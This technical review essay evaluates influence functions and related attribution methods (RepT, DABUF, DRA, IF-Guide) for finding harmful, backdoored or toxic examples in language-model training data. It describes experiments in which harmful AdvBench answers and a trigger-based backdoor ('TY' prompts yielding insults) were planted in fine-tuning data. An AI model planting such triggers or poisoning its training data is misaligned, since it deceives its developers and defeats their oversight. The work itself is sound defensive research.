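In an early test of influence functions on harmful fine-tuning data, Li and colleagues (2024) mixed 20 harmful examples with ordinary instructions, fine-tuned two language models on the mixture, and checked whether influence scores could identify the harmful ones. The scores worked well when half of the data was harmful. When only 8% was harmful, they mostly failed, and on one model they did far worse than guessing.

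Much of the failure that Li and colleagues found seems to come from their approximations and from differences in gradient size. Their conclusion that influence functions are poorly suited to language models is therefore broader than their results support.

### The experiment

The harmful examples use the first 20 prompts of AdvBench, a collection of requests for help with crimes and other harms. Li and colleagues generated the answers with TinyLlama, a small model without safety training. The harmless examples come from Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions. The paper's text gives 20, 120 and 240 harmless examples for the three mixtures, but its results tables list 20, 60 and 230. The tables are probably right, since 20 harmful examples make up the stated 25% of a mixture only if there are 60 harmless ones, and the text later mentions 230.

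They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on these mixtures with LoRA, for up to 50 passes over the data. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 0.24% on the remaining AdvBench prompts. Fine-tuning on the harmless examples alone raised it to only 0.48%, but including the few harmful examples raised it to 90.48%. Mistral's rate rose from 0% to 90.35%.

Li and colleagues compared four scores. Gradient similarity is the plain dot product of gradients, LiSSA and DataInf approximate the inverse Hessian, and representation similarity compares final-layer activations at the last token. For each target, the researchers recorded whether the top-ranked training example was harmful. They also measured coverage, the share of harmful examples among the top 20.

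| Model | Score | Top example harmful, 50% harmful data | Same, 25% harmful data | Same, 8% harmful data | Coverage, 8% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Gradient similarity | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama 2 | LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| Llama 2 | DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama 2 | Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 51.3% |
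| Mistral | Gradient similarity | 82.5% | 35.0% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral | LiSSA | 82.5% | 35.0% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| Mistral | DataInf | 92.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral | Representation similarity | 100% | 98.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |
| – | Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 8% | 8% |

Representation similarity clearly does best on the top-ranked example, but it is a much weaker filter than that column suggests. At 8% harmful data, its top 20 contained about ten harmful examples on Llama 2 and about three on Mistral. Deleting the top 20 for a single target would have left about half of the harmful data in place for Llama 2 and most of it for Mistral. The method reliably finds one close match for a harmful answer, which is easier than finding the whole group. Averaging the scores over many targets might find more harmful examples, but Li and colleagues do not report that.

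The pattern was similar in other tasks. In one, the model had to apply one of ten transformations to a sentence, such as reversing the order of its words. On Llama 2, the top example under gradient similarity came from the right category for 14% of test sentences, compared with 10% for guessing. DataInf reached 39% and representation similarity 100%. But on arithmetic word problems of ten types, all three gradient-based scores reached 98% or 99%. The answers to these problems follow a fixed template for each type, which probably makes their gradients easy to match.

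### Why the scores did worse than guessing

If the scores were just noise, the top-ranked example would be harmful about 8% of the time. On Llama 2, it was harmful only 0.1% of the time with gradient similarity and 0.3% with LiSSA, so something systematically ranked harmless examples first. DataInf had the same problem on Mistral. With 25% harmful data, its top-ranked example was harmful only 7.5% of the time.

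The coverage results for Llama 2 show nearly three harmful examples in the top 20, compared with 1.6 expected by chance. The scores therefore carried a weak signal in the right direction, but a few harmless examples seem to have ranked first for almost every target. For an answer about insider trading, for example, gradient similarity and LiSSA both ranked an explanation of linear regression first. DataInf's top result was tips for recycling paper, whereas representation similarity's was instructions for identity theft.

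Gradient size could explain this pattern. The dot product scales with gradient size, so a training example with a very large gradient can rank near the top for many unrelated targets. Adding more harmless examples makes such outliers more likely, which may be why the scores got worse as the harmful share fell.

Short answers are one cause of long gradients. An example's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, which partly cancel out. If the token gradients were unrelated vectors of length 1, their average over n tokens would be about 1/√n long, or 0.2 for a 25-token answer and 0.05 for a 400-token answer. The short answer would then score four times as high at the same angle.

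The same four researchers later found this relationship in real models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), they report that gradient length falls as answers get longer, with a long tail of short answers that have very large gradients. They also tested how well TracIn, a sum of gradient dot products, finds 250 harmful examples among 5,000. Normalising the gradients raised its AUPRC on all three models, from 0.117 to 0.332, from 0.261 to 0.561, and from 0.172 to 0.592.

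Normalising had the opposite effect when the bad examples were short. In another test, 100 of 1,000 training examples contained a factual error, such as giving "Na" as the element with atomic number 47. The sample answers in the paper are single sentences. Normalising lowered TracIn's AUPRC for both kinds of error tested and all three models, in one case from 0.702 to 0.471. The bias towards short answers seems to have helped TracIn find these errors. This makes it more likely that length is a real cause, since a general improvement in the method would have helped in both tests.

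However, length alone may not explain the 2024 results. The top-ranked harmless examples that the paper shows have answers of several sentences. Gradients also tend to be large when the model predicts an answer badly. The paper doesn't report gradient sizes for individual examples, so it is unclear which cause mattered more.

The small share of harmful data does not by itself explain the failure either. The benchmark by Jiao and colleagues includes a test with 70 unsafe examples from JailbreakBench among 10,000 harmless chats, a share of 0.7%. With Llama 3.2 1B, the plain dot product, DataInf and EK-FAC all reached an AUPRC of 1.000. On unsafe examples from ToxicChat, the same methods scored 0.212, 0.215 and 0.264. Jiao and colleagues suggest that JailbreakBench is easier because its examples are highly structured.

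### Three proposed explanations

Li and colleagues offer three reasons for the failure: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether the model has converged, and a mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour.

**Errors in the inverse Hessian.** They argue that the Hessian of a model fine-tuned with LoRA has low rank, so the loss curves in only a few directions. Damping would then make (H + λI)⁻¹ almost equal to I/λ, and every Hessian-based score would reduce to a multiple of the plain dot product.

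This is true in flat directions but not necessarily in curved ones. In a direction with curvature μ, the correct factor is 1/(μ + λ). With λ = 0.1 and μ = 10, that is about 0.1, while I/λ gives 10, about a hundred times too large. There are few curved directions, but they are often the ones that matter. For example, DataInf builds its Hessian from the training gradients, so every training gradient lies entirely within that matrix's curved directions, even if the matrix has low rank. The accuracy of I/λ therefore depends on how large the curvature is compared with λ. Li and colleagues illustrate their argument with simulated random matrices and do not measure this ratio in a fine-tuned model.

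Their results don't fully fit the argument either. DataInf often differed a lot from gradient similarity. With 25% harmful data, DataInf's top example was harmful 52.5% of the time on Llama 2 and 7.5% on Mistral, compared with 29.2% and 35.0% for gradient similarity. LiSSA did stay close to gradient similarity in most settings, but there is a simpler reason for that. LiSSA starts from the plain gradient and corrects it round by round, and Li and colleagues ran only ten rounds. Without damping, it should eventually multiply the gradient by 100 in a direction with curvature 0.01 and by 1,000 in a direction with curvature 0.001. After ten rounds, the factors are 10.5 and 10.9, so the two directions still have nearly equal weight.

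In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) note that iterative methods like LiSSA often need thousands of steps. They tested whether a more accurate Hessian gives better influence scores by training small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and retraining them about 5,000 times per setting to compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix generally did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix split into blocks, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its last step of remeasuring the curvature. All the methods did worse in deeper networks.

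Approximation error is therefore a problem, and it could be severe in language models, which have many layers. Li and colleagues call it inevitable, but their experiment can't show that, because they tested only two approximations and stopped one of them very early. It is also unclear how far the results on digits apply to language models. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from EK-FAC's last step in their small language models.

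Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum. Li and colleagues computed scores at several checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that DataInf and gradient similarity had low, unstable accuracy, while representation similarity stayed accurate. They suggest that gradients become less informative as the model converges.

The instability is a practical problem because a developer has to choose a checkpoint without knowing which one will work. It is weaker evidence that convergence itself causes the failure. In Hong and colleagues' digit experiments, the LDS rose as training went from 10 to 100 epochs, then levelled off towards 1,000. Scores computed closer to convergence were better, and the choice of Hessian approximation mattered less.

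The paper also wrongly states that the cross-entropy loss is strongly convex and that the influence formula therefore applies directly to language models. Cross-entropy is convex in the model's output scores, but not in the parameters of a neural network. LoRA is a counterexample. It adds the product BA of two trained matrices to a layer, and flipping the signs of both matrices leaves the product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Halfway between these two sets of parameters, all the entries are zero, which restores the original model, and that model fits the fine-tuning data worse. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The mistake doesn't affect the measured accuracies, but it removes the paper's theoretical reason to expect the formula to work.

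**Parameters and behaviour.** Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental explanation to be that the size of a change in a model's parameters is a poor guide to the change in its behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 whether the data was harmless or harmful, but the attack success rate changed by 0.24 percentage points with harmless data and by 90.71 with harmful data. The models trained on harmful and on mixed data were 0.16 apart in their parameters, but their attack success rates differed by only 0.47 points.

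These figures show that the distance between two models is a poor measure of how differently they behave. An influence score for a target doesn't use that distance. It multiplies the predicted parameter change by the target's gradient, so it depends on direction. If the target's gradient is (1, 0), then to first order a move of (−0.13, 0) lowers the target loss by 0.13, while an equally long move of (0, 0.13) doesn't change it.

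A stronger version of this objection is that the score predicts the average loss over all the tokens of one particular text, while a developer cares whether the model will comply with harmful requests. Compliance may depend largely on the first few words of the answer, which contribute little to the average over a long text. The mismatch would then be between the loss and the behaviour, and a better target could reduce it.

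### What the experiment left out

The 2024 paper doesn't test EK-FAC, although Grosse and colleagues had used it on much larger models a year earlier. Testing it might not have changed the overall result, since it was little better than the plain dot product at finding unsafe examples in the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues.

The lack of normalised gradients is a more serious gap. Later studies usually normalise them, either by using cosine similarity or by rescaling the gradients after the Hessian correction. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale them to stop a few very large gradients from dominating the scores. The below-chance results on Llama 2 are expected without normalisation, so they are weak evidence about methods that include it.

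Li and colleagues also never retrained the models without the examples each method flagged. They assumed the harmful examples were the most influential. That is reasonable for the group as a whole, because models trained only on the harmless data were safe. But a developer can't learn from this how much each example contributed, or whether deleting half of the group would have made the models any safer.

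They did retrain models in the sorting tasks, using only the examples each method selected. For sentence transformations and emotion recognition, selecting by representation similarity produced better models than selecting by influence functions. For arithmetic, all the selections worked about as well as the full dataset. This supports their preference for activations, but the test measured which examples help a model learn a task, whereas a safety filter has to find the examples whose removal makes a model safer.

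### Tracing through activations and their gradients

In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues propose a replacement called representation gradient tracing, or RepT. It still uses gradients, but with respect to the model's activations instead of its parameters. The method works as follows:

1. Choose one layer, using a small set of sample texts. The default is the layer whose activations differ most from those of the layer before it, or the last layer if no layer stands out.
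2. Record the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer. This describes how the activations would have to change to make the answer more likely.
4. Join the two vectors into a single signature for the example.
5. Score each training example by the cosine similarity between its signature and the target's.

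The signature avoids two of the problems in the earlier experiment. It uses single tokens, so its size stays stable as answers get longer, and cosine similarity removes most of the remaining effect of size. It also focuses on the start of the answer, where the model may begin to comply or refuse.

Li and colleagues tested RepT on Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, using two datasets. The first contained 4,750 Alpaca examples and 250 harmful ones. In the second, they planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes unwanted behaviour, by adding "TY" to the start of 250 of the 5,000 prompts and inserting an insult into their answers. Fine-tuning on either dataset produced the unwanted behaviour in at least 99% of test cases. The table gives the AUPRC for finding the planted examples, which made up 5% of each dataset.

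| Method | Harmful: Llama 2 | Harmful: Qwen 2.5 | Harmful: Llama 3 | Backdoor: Llama 2 | Backdoor: Qwen 2.5 | Backdoor: Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.086 | 0.116 | 0.222 | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| DataInf | 0.020 | 0.053 | 0.140 | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| LESS | 0.591 | 0.728 | 0.642 | 0.087 | 0.113 | 0.048 |
| RepT | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

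RepT's results are nearly perfect, and its lead is especially large on the backdoor data. LESS normalises its gradients and still does little better than chance there, so gradient size can't be the only weakness of parameter gradients. Apart from the trigger and the insult, the poisoned examples are ordinary Alpaca examples, so most of each gradient probably reflects the ordinary text. RepT uses the model's internal state just before the answer begins, which must already reflect the trigger if the model has learned the backdoor.

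RepT also needs little computation. On Llama 2 7B with LoRA, it took 0.37 hours, compared with 0.56 for LESS and 10.28 for DataInf. When the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's parameters, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140. On Llama 2 70B, RepT and LESS took about the same time, but 98.5% of RepT's top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS.

The paper reports two precisions for LESS on what appears to be the same Llama 2 7B test, with 42.5% of its top 100 examples harmful in one table and 85.1% in another. RepT scores much higher either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The main comparison also leaves out ordinary representation similarity, which did best in the 2024 experiment, and EK-FAC. A separate test shows that the full signature works better than either of its halves, so the activation gradient seems to help.

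The datasets may also be unusually easy for this method. The harmful examples come from a different source than the harmless ones, and in the samples shown, their answers open with phrases like "Sure, here's". A score based on the first token of the answer could pick up this difference in style. For the backdoor data, a text search for the repeated insult might work just as well.

Safe refusals of harmful requests would be a harder test for RepT. Half of its signature depends only on the prompt, so only the other half could distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer to the same request. Jiao and colleagues found that such refusals greatly reduced the accuracy of representation similarity, but Li and colleagues didn't include them. They also didn't retrain a model without the examples RepT flagged, so its near-perfect detection scores don't show how much safer filtering would make a model.

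## A few dozen unsafe replies among forty thousand chats

Harmful replies are usually rare in real fine-tuning data, which may also include safe refusals of similar requests. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a filter called DABUF under both conditions and then retrained models on the filtered data. DABUF ranks training examples by gradient similarity to a small set of confirmed unsafe replies. It found unsafe replies better than the moderation classifier WildGuard on one dataset and worse on another. Removing the 100 highest-ranked examples made Llama 3 8B much safer on the second dataset, but the improvement on the first was too small to distinguish from chance.

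### The mixture

Pan and colleagues mixed examples from one of two smaller datasets into 41,573 conversations from UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary chatbot dialogues. ToxicChat consists of real users' exchanges with a chatbot, and XSTest-Response has 446 replies with labels for harmful requests and harmful answers. Both supplied unsafe replies as well as safe replies, mostly refusals, to risky requests.

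| | ToxicChat mixture | XSTest mixture |
|---|---|---|
| UltraChat conversations | 41,573 | 41,573 |
| Safe replies to risky requests | 127 | 121 |
| Unsafe replies | 97 | 65 |
| Unsafe share of the data | 0.23% | 0.16% |
| Prompts held back for testing | 30 | 20 |

The paper puts the unsafe share below 0.025%, but that would be about ten examples at most. The counts fit a limit of 0.25%, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

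The refusals make the task harder because they share topics and vocabulary with the unsafe replies. A developer also wants to keep them, since they teach the model to refuse. A filter that recognised every risky request but ignored the reply would rank all 224 risky exchanges in the ToxicChat mixture first, in random order, and its AUPRC would be about 97/224, or 0.43. On the XSTest mixture it would be about 0.35. Random ordering of the whole dataset would give about 0.002. A filter can therefore score 0.4, far better than chance, without telling a refusal from a harmful answer.

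### Why a long unsafe answer is a poor target

DABUF scores each example essentially as LESS does, by the cosine similarity between the example's gradient, projected to 8,192 numbers, and the summed gradient of the target set. The formula also includes the average learning rate, which doesn't change the ranking because it is the same for every example.

Pan and colleagues found that using an unsafe answer from the fine-tuned model as the target, the obvious choice, often works badly when the answers are long, because most of the words in a harmful answer are harmless. Instructions for a crime also contain articles, polite openings and ordinary facts. The few tokens that make the answer unsafe have larger gradients than the rest, but the many harmless tokens can still outweigh them when the gradients are summed.

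For example, suppose an answer has 200 tokens, 10 of them unsafe. Each unsafe token has a gradient of length 3 in an "unsafe" direction, and each of the other 190 has a gradient of length 1 in an "ordinary prose" direction. The answer's total gradient is (30, 190). Its cosine similarity with a harmless chat, whose gradient lies entirely in the second direction, is 0.988. Its similarity with another unsafe answer, whose gradient is (30, 170), is 1.000. The second unsafe answer still ranks above the harmless chat, but by so little that a difference in topic or format could reverse the order.

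Adding more target answers solves only part of the problem. Each target's gradient may also have a component that reflects its topic. If these components are unrelated, averaging 25 targets shrinks them to a fifth of their size. The ordinary-prose component is common to all the targets, so averaging does not shrink it.

RepT, the method by Li and colleagues, reduces such noise by using only two token positions. Another option is to score a text token by token. Pan and colleagues instead changed the target set, and in a later version of the method also changed the gradients.

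### Confirmed training examples as targets

For long answers, DABUF replaces the model's own outputs with unsafe examples from the training data. It works as follows:

1. Llama Guard 3 8B, a moderation classifier from Meta, screens the whole training set and flags possible unsafe examples. There were always well under 200 of these.
2. People read the flagged examples and discard the false alarms, which can be numerous.
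3. The confirmed examples become the target set.
4. The gradient score ranks the whole training set against them, and the developer removes the top of the ranking.

The confirmed examples are also long answers with many harmless words, so using them doesn't remove the noise described above. They probably help because they come from the same source as the unsafe examples still hidden in the data and share their format and style. The choice of target text also made a large difference to LESS in the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues.

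This choice complicates the evaluation because the target examples are also in the dataset that DABUF ranks, so each one is compared with a sum that includes its own gradient. If 16 target gradients were orthogonal and equal in length, each would still have a cosine similarity of 0.25 with their sum, whereas two unrelated random vectors of 8,192 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.01. The confirmed examples would therefore rank near the top even if the method could not find any others, and counting them as detections makes DABUF look better than it is. Since the developer already knows about these examples, the evaluation should measure how many others DABUF finds.

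The comparison also needs a baseline with the same human help. Pan and colleagues compare DABUF with Llama Guard alone, but not with Llama Guard followed by the human check. A developer who has paid people to read 200 examples could delete only the ones they confirm as unsafe, or could have them read the 200 examples that WildGuard ranks highest instead.

The target set also determines which harms the filter can find. Suppose it contains eight examples of fraud and two of self-harm, and the gradients for the two harms are unrelated and equal in length. A new fraud example would have a similarity of 0.97 with the sum, and a new self-harm example only 0.24. Scoring each training example against the nearest cluster of targets, as Reddy and colleagues do, avoids this imbalance. Clustering cannot help find a kind of harm that Llama Guard missed entirely, because the target set contains no examples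 of it.

### Removing what the gradients have in common

Pan and colleagues later revised the method and renamed it Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA). The revised paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. DRA treats the harmless words as the central problem and tries to remove their effect from both the training examples and the targets. It works with gradients or with hidden states (the model's internal activations).

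DRA first centres the vectors by subtracting their average over the data. This removes whatever a typical example contains, including most of the ordinary-prose component. DRA then whitens the vectors, rescaling each direction so that the data varies equally in all of them, and finally keeps only the informative dimensions.

The earlier example shows why this can help. Suppose the average training gradient is (0, 190), and the standard deviation is 3 in the unsafe direction and 20 in the ordinary one. Centring changes the target from (30, 190) to (30, 0), and whitening then changes it to (10, 0).

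| Training example | Original gradient | Similarity to target | After centring | After whitening | New similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer | (30, 170) | 1.000 | (30, −20) | (10, −1) | 0.995 |
| Harmless chat | (0, 210) | 0.988 | (0, 20) | (0, 1) | 0.000 |

The gap between the two examples grows from 0.012 to 0.995. Real gradients don't separate into one unsafe direction and one ordinary direction, so the gain in practice will be much smaller.

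With gradients, whitening also brings back something close to the Hessian correction that DABUF leaves out. If C is the covariance matrix of the training gradients, the dot product of two whitened gradients g and h is

gᵀ C⁻¹ h

This has the same form as the influence formula, with C in place of the Hessian. Like an undamped inverse, whitening inflates directions in which the data barely varies. Dropping the uninformative dimensions limits this inflation.

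Pan and colleagues report that DRA significantly improves data attribution for jailbreaks and gender bias, and that it outperforms the best existing detectors, most of which are moderation classifiers. The first version of the method had more mixed results against these detectors.

### Comparison with moderation classifiers and GradSafe

Pan and colleagues compared DABUF with four existing detectors. Three are moderation classifiers: Llama Guard, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation service, which gives a confidence for each of 11 categories of harm. The fourth, GradSafe, pairs a prompt with a compliant reply and examines the resulting gradient on the parameters of Llama 2 that matter most for safety. Like DABUF, it uses gradients, but it doesn't trace a model's behaviour to its training data.

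GradSafe ignores the reply, so it can't tell a refusal from a harmful answer to the same request. Unless the prompts themselves differ, its AUPRC should not rise much above the 0.43 and 0.35 of a filter that recognises only risky requests. GradSafe is meant to screen incoming prompts, and a poor result here would be weak evidence of how well it does that.

DABUF had an AUPRC of 0.520 on the ToxicChat mixture, compared with 0.445 for WildGuard. WildGuard did better on the XSTest mixture, with 0.859 against DABUF's 0.741.

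The labels may explain part of this reversal. WildGuard and XSTest-Response come from the same research team, so the classifier and the labels probably share a definition of harm. ToxicChat has one label for toxic prompts and another for jailbreaking. Pan and colleagues treat the jailbreaking label as a sign that the reply is unsafe, although a jailbreak attempt can fail. If some of the 97 "unsafe" replies are harmless, a classifier that correctly passes them is marked wrong. A gradient score could still flag them because they resemble the other jailbreak exchanges.

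Pan and colleagues object to moderation classifiers because training one takes a lot of data and computing, and because each covers only the harms its developers defined in advance. The first objection matters little to someone who only wants to filter a dataset, because WildGuard and Llama Guard already exist and, unlike DABUF, don't need a model fine-tuned on the suspect data. The second is stronger, but in the jailbreak experiments DABUF depends on Llama Guard for its targets, so it partly inherits Llama Guard's categories.

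A third argument is that influence scores might select the most damaging examples even if they find fewer harmful examples overall. Only retraining can test this.

### Retraining without the top 100

Pan and colleagues removed the 100 examples that DABUF ranked highest and fine-tuned again. They also trained a model on the UltraChat conversations alone, which shows roughly how safe the model would be without the planted replies. The table shows how many test prompts Llama 3 8B answered unsafely, calculated from the published percentages.

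| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 28 of 30 (93.3%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mixture after filtering with DABUF | 26 of 30 (86.7%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| UltraChat only | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |

On XSTest, filtering removed nine-tenths of the harm that the planted replies had caused. If we treat the prompts as independent, a gap between 10 and 1 out of 20 would arise by chance in about 3 of 1,000 such tests.

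On ToxicChat, the model trained on UltraChat alone still gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the prompts, so most of the unsafe answers didn't come from the planted replies. Adding those replies raised the number of unsafe answers by eight. Filtering lowered it by two, which is well within the noise.

DABUF therefore made the model much safer on the dataset where DABUF was worse than WildGuard at detection, and barely safer on the one where it was better. One reason may be that deleting 100 examples allows for 35 mistakes when there are 65 to catch, but only three when there are 97. With an AUPRC of 0.520, the ranking probably left a large part of the 97 in the data. Even a few could do damage, as 20 harmful examples did in the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, although those made up a much larger share of a much smaller dataset.

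A larger cut might have worked better. Removing 1,000 examples would take out only 2.4% of the data, and most of those examples would be ordinary chats, which are plentiful. But the safe refusals probably rank just below the unsafe replies, so a larger cut could also delete many of the examples that teach the model to refuse. The 2025 version of the paper doesn't test capability. Removing 100 of more than 41,000 conversations is unlikely to make a model noticeably less capable, but a larger cut would need a capability test.

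The lack of a random-removal baseline matters less here than in most studies. A random set of 100 examples would contain an unsafe reply only about a fifth of the time, so deleting it should do almost nothing beyond the usual variation between training runs. That variation is the bigger concern, because a different result on a single prompt changes the attack success rate by 3.3 points on ToxicChat and 5 points on XSTest.

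Gemma, an open model from Google, had a lower attack success rate when trained on the filtered mixture than when trained on UltraChat alone, which never contained the unsafe replies. With only 20 to 30 prompts, noise is the simplest explanation. The refusals could also have contributed, since they stay in the mixture unless the filter deletes them and were never in the UltraChat-only data. If so, the UltraChat-only model doesn't set a true lower limit on the attack success rate, and a perfect filter could do better than the last row of the table suggests.

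Pan and colleagues report that DABUF led to safer retrained models than the existing detectors did. A retraining test in a later benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, including Yijun Pan, supports this finding. The test averaged results over five rounds of generating answers, which reduces sampling noise but not variation between training runs. It used only mixtures without safe refusals, so it doesn't show whether the advantage holds in the harder setting that Pan and colleagues used.

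The jailbreak experiments simulate an adversary who plants the unsafe replies, but those replies are not designed to evade the filter. Pan and colleagues warn that someone who controls part of the training data can manipulate influence scores.

### Biased biographies

The second experiment tests the claim that influence scores can find problems outside a moderation classifier's categories. Pan and colleagues placed 150 gender-biased biographies in a dataset of 10,000 (1.5%) and tried to find them. A biased biography may contain nothing toxic, violent or illegal, so an ordinary moderation classifier has little to detect.

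The model's outputs in this task are short, and DABUF could use them directly as targets, without Llama Guard or the human check. This fits the explanation for the failure on long answers. If the answer in the earlier example had 10 unsafe tokens and only 10 harmless ones, its gradient would be (30, 10), and its similarity with a harmless chat would fall from 0.988 to 0.32.

DABUF's AUPRC was up to 44.1 points higher than that of the existing detectors, a far larger lead than the 7.5 points on ToxicChat. Much of this gap arises because the existing detectors were built for a different task. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who learns of biased outputs can use DABUF to search for their source without first training a new classifier.

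An LLM judge with a rubric for gender bias would be a fairer comparison and wouldn't need a new classifier either. But a judge that reads one biography at a time could miss a bias that appears only across many of them, such as a tendency to describe women as nurses and men as surgeons.

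## Toxic text scored token by token

A long document may contain a single insult, and deleting the document loses everything else in it. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) kept the documents and used influence scores to find the individual tokens that promote toxic output, then trained language models to make those tokens less likely. This reduced toxicity much more than deleting documents did. But most of the gain over a plain toxicity filter seems to come from penalizing tokens during training, not from using influence scores to choose them. The experiments also used web text rather than chats or instructions.

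### Deleting whole documents first

Coalson and colleagues began with the ordinary filter. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, from scratch on a billion tokens of web text from OpenWebText, cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens. They wanted to use the model's own toxic outputs as the target set, but these were too rare and too similar to one another, so they used toxic completions from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of sentence openings and their continuations. They scored every training chunk against the average gradient of these completions, using EK-FAC, then deleted the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50% and retrained the model from scratch.

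Each model generated 25 short completions for each of up to 10,000 other prompts from the benchmark, and a classifier called Detoxify scored the toxicity of every completion from 0 to 1. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts with at least one completion that scores 0.5 or more. Both measures are strict. If 3% of completions were toxic, independently of each other, TP would be 53%.

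Deleting up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the data lowered toxicity by a third, but perplexity rose by 21%. Accuracy also fell by 13% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage.

Coalson and colleagues conclude that standard influence functions don't find the harmful training data, but they did not check how many of the top-ranked chunks were toxic, and they report no random-removal baseline. When they used Detoxify to replace toxic chunks with clean text, the same model's EMT fell by 39% and its perplexity hardly changed. Toxic text was therefore not spread too thinly for deletion to work, and the influence scores missed many of the useful deletions.

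### From documents to tokens

The top-ranked documents often contained common, harmless tokens such as punctuation and "the". Pan and colleagues had the same problem with the harmless words in unsafe answers. Coalson and colleagues subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic completions from that of toxic ones, a contrast similar to the one Sindlinger and colleagues used for grammar. They used about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 non-toxic completions, though 10,000 in total worked almost as well.

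They also scored each token separately. A document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so its gradient is a sum too, and the influence score splits exactly:

**score of token j = (ḡ_toxic − ḡ_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token j)**

Here ḡ_toxic and ḡ_safe are the average loss gradients of the toxic and safe completions. A positive score means learning to predict the token makes toxic completions more likely relative to safe ones. The published formula has a minus sign in front because it uses gradients of the log-probability. In an earlier version of the paper, Coalson and colleagues left out the minus sign, which reverses the ranking.

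Suppose a chunk contains five insulting tokens that score 3 each and 2,043 ordinary tokens that score −0.01 each. The total is about −5.4, so a document-level filter would treat the chunk as reducing toxicity, even though the insult is still visible in the token scores.

Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens did not work well, so the selection has three steps:

1. Mark every token whose score is in the top 1% of the whole dataset.
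2. For each document, count the marked tokens and add up their scores. Scale both figures to run from 0 to 1, and rank the documents by the harmonic mean of the two.
3. Go down this ranking and select the marked tokens, plus one neighbour on each side, until the selection reaches 2% of the dataset, or 20 million tokens.

The harmonic mean favours documents with many influential tokens over those with one extreme score. A document with scaled values of 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.18, while one with two values of 0.4 gets 0.4.

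### The penalty

Ordinary training raises the probability p of every token, given the text before it. IF-Guide reverses the sign for the selected tokens:

**loss = −Σ log p (other tokens) + λ Σ log p (selected tokens)**

With λ = 0, the model isn't trained to predict the selected tokens. With λ = 1, the value Coalson and colleagues chose, it learns to avoid them as strongly as it learns to predict the rest.

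For example, in part of the sentence "The minister called them idiots and left", only "idiots" scores above the threshold. The selection also includes its two neighbours, "them" and "and". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Token | p | Ordinary loss | Loss with λ = 0 | Loss with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| called | 0.05 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| them | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |
| idiots | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0 | −3.9 |
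| and | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| left | 0.04 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Total | | 12.9 | 6.2 | −0.5 |

All the words stay in the model's input, so the model still learns to predict "left" after the insult. But it also learns to avoid the harmless words "them" and "and" in this context.

The penalty has no lower limit, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. It pushes down the model's output score for "idiots" with a strength of 1 − p, or 0.98, which doesn't fade as the word becomes less likely. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested a gentler penalty, −log(1 − p), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. Its push has a strength of only p, or 0.02 here. The unlimited penalty may explain why IF-Guide's training broke down when λ was above 1, with the models repeating tokens endlessly.

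### Results for models trained from scratch

Coalson and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each for four passes over the billion tokens. Three were Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and the fourth used the architecture of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared IF-Guide with four alternatives. Word filtering replaces documents that contain a listed bad word, and Detoxify filtering replaces documents that the classifier flags. DPO fine-tunes the finished model on pairs of preferred and rejected completions. RAD uses a second model to steer each word choice during generation. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B.

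| Method | EMT | TP | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.591 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Word filtering | 0.458 | 0.448 | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Detoxify filtering | 0.375 | 0.357 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.433 | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 0.162 | 0.138 | – | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.065 | 22.22 | 46.4% |
| IF-Guide and RAD | 0.038 | 0.020 | – | 47.4% |

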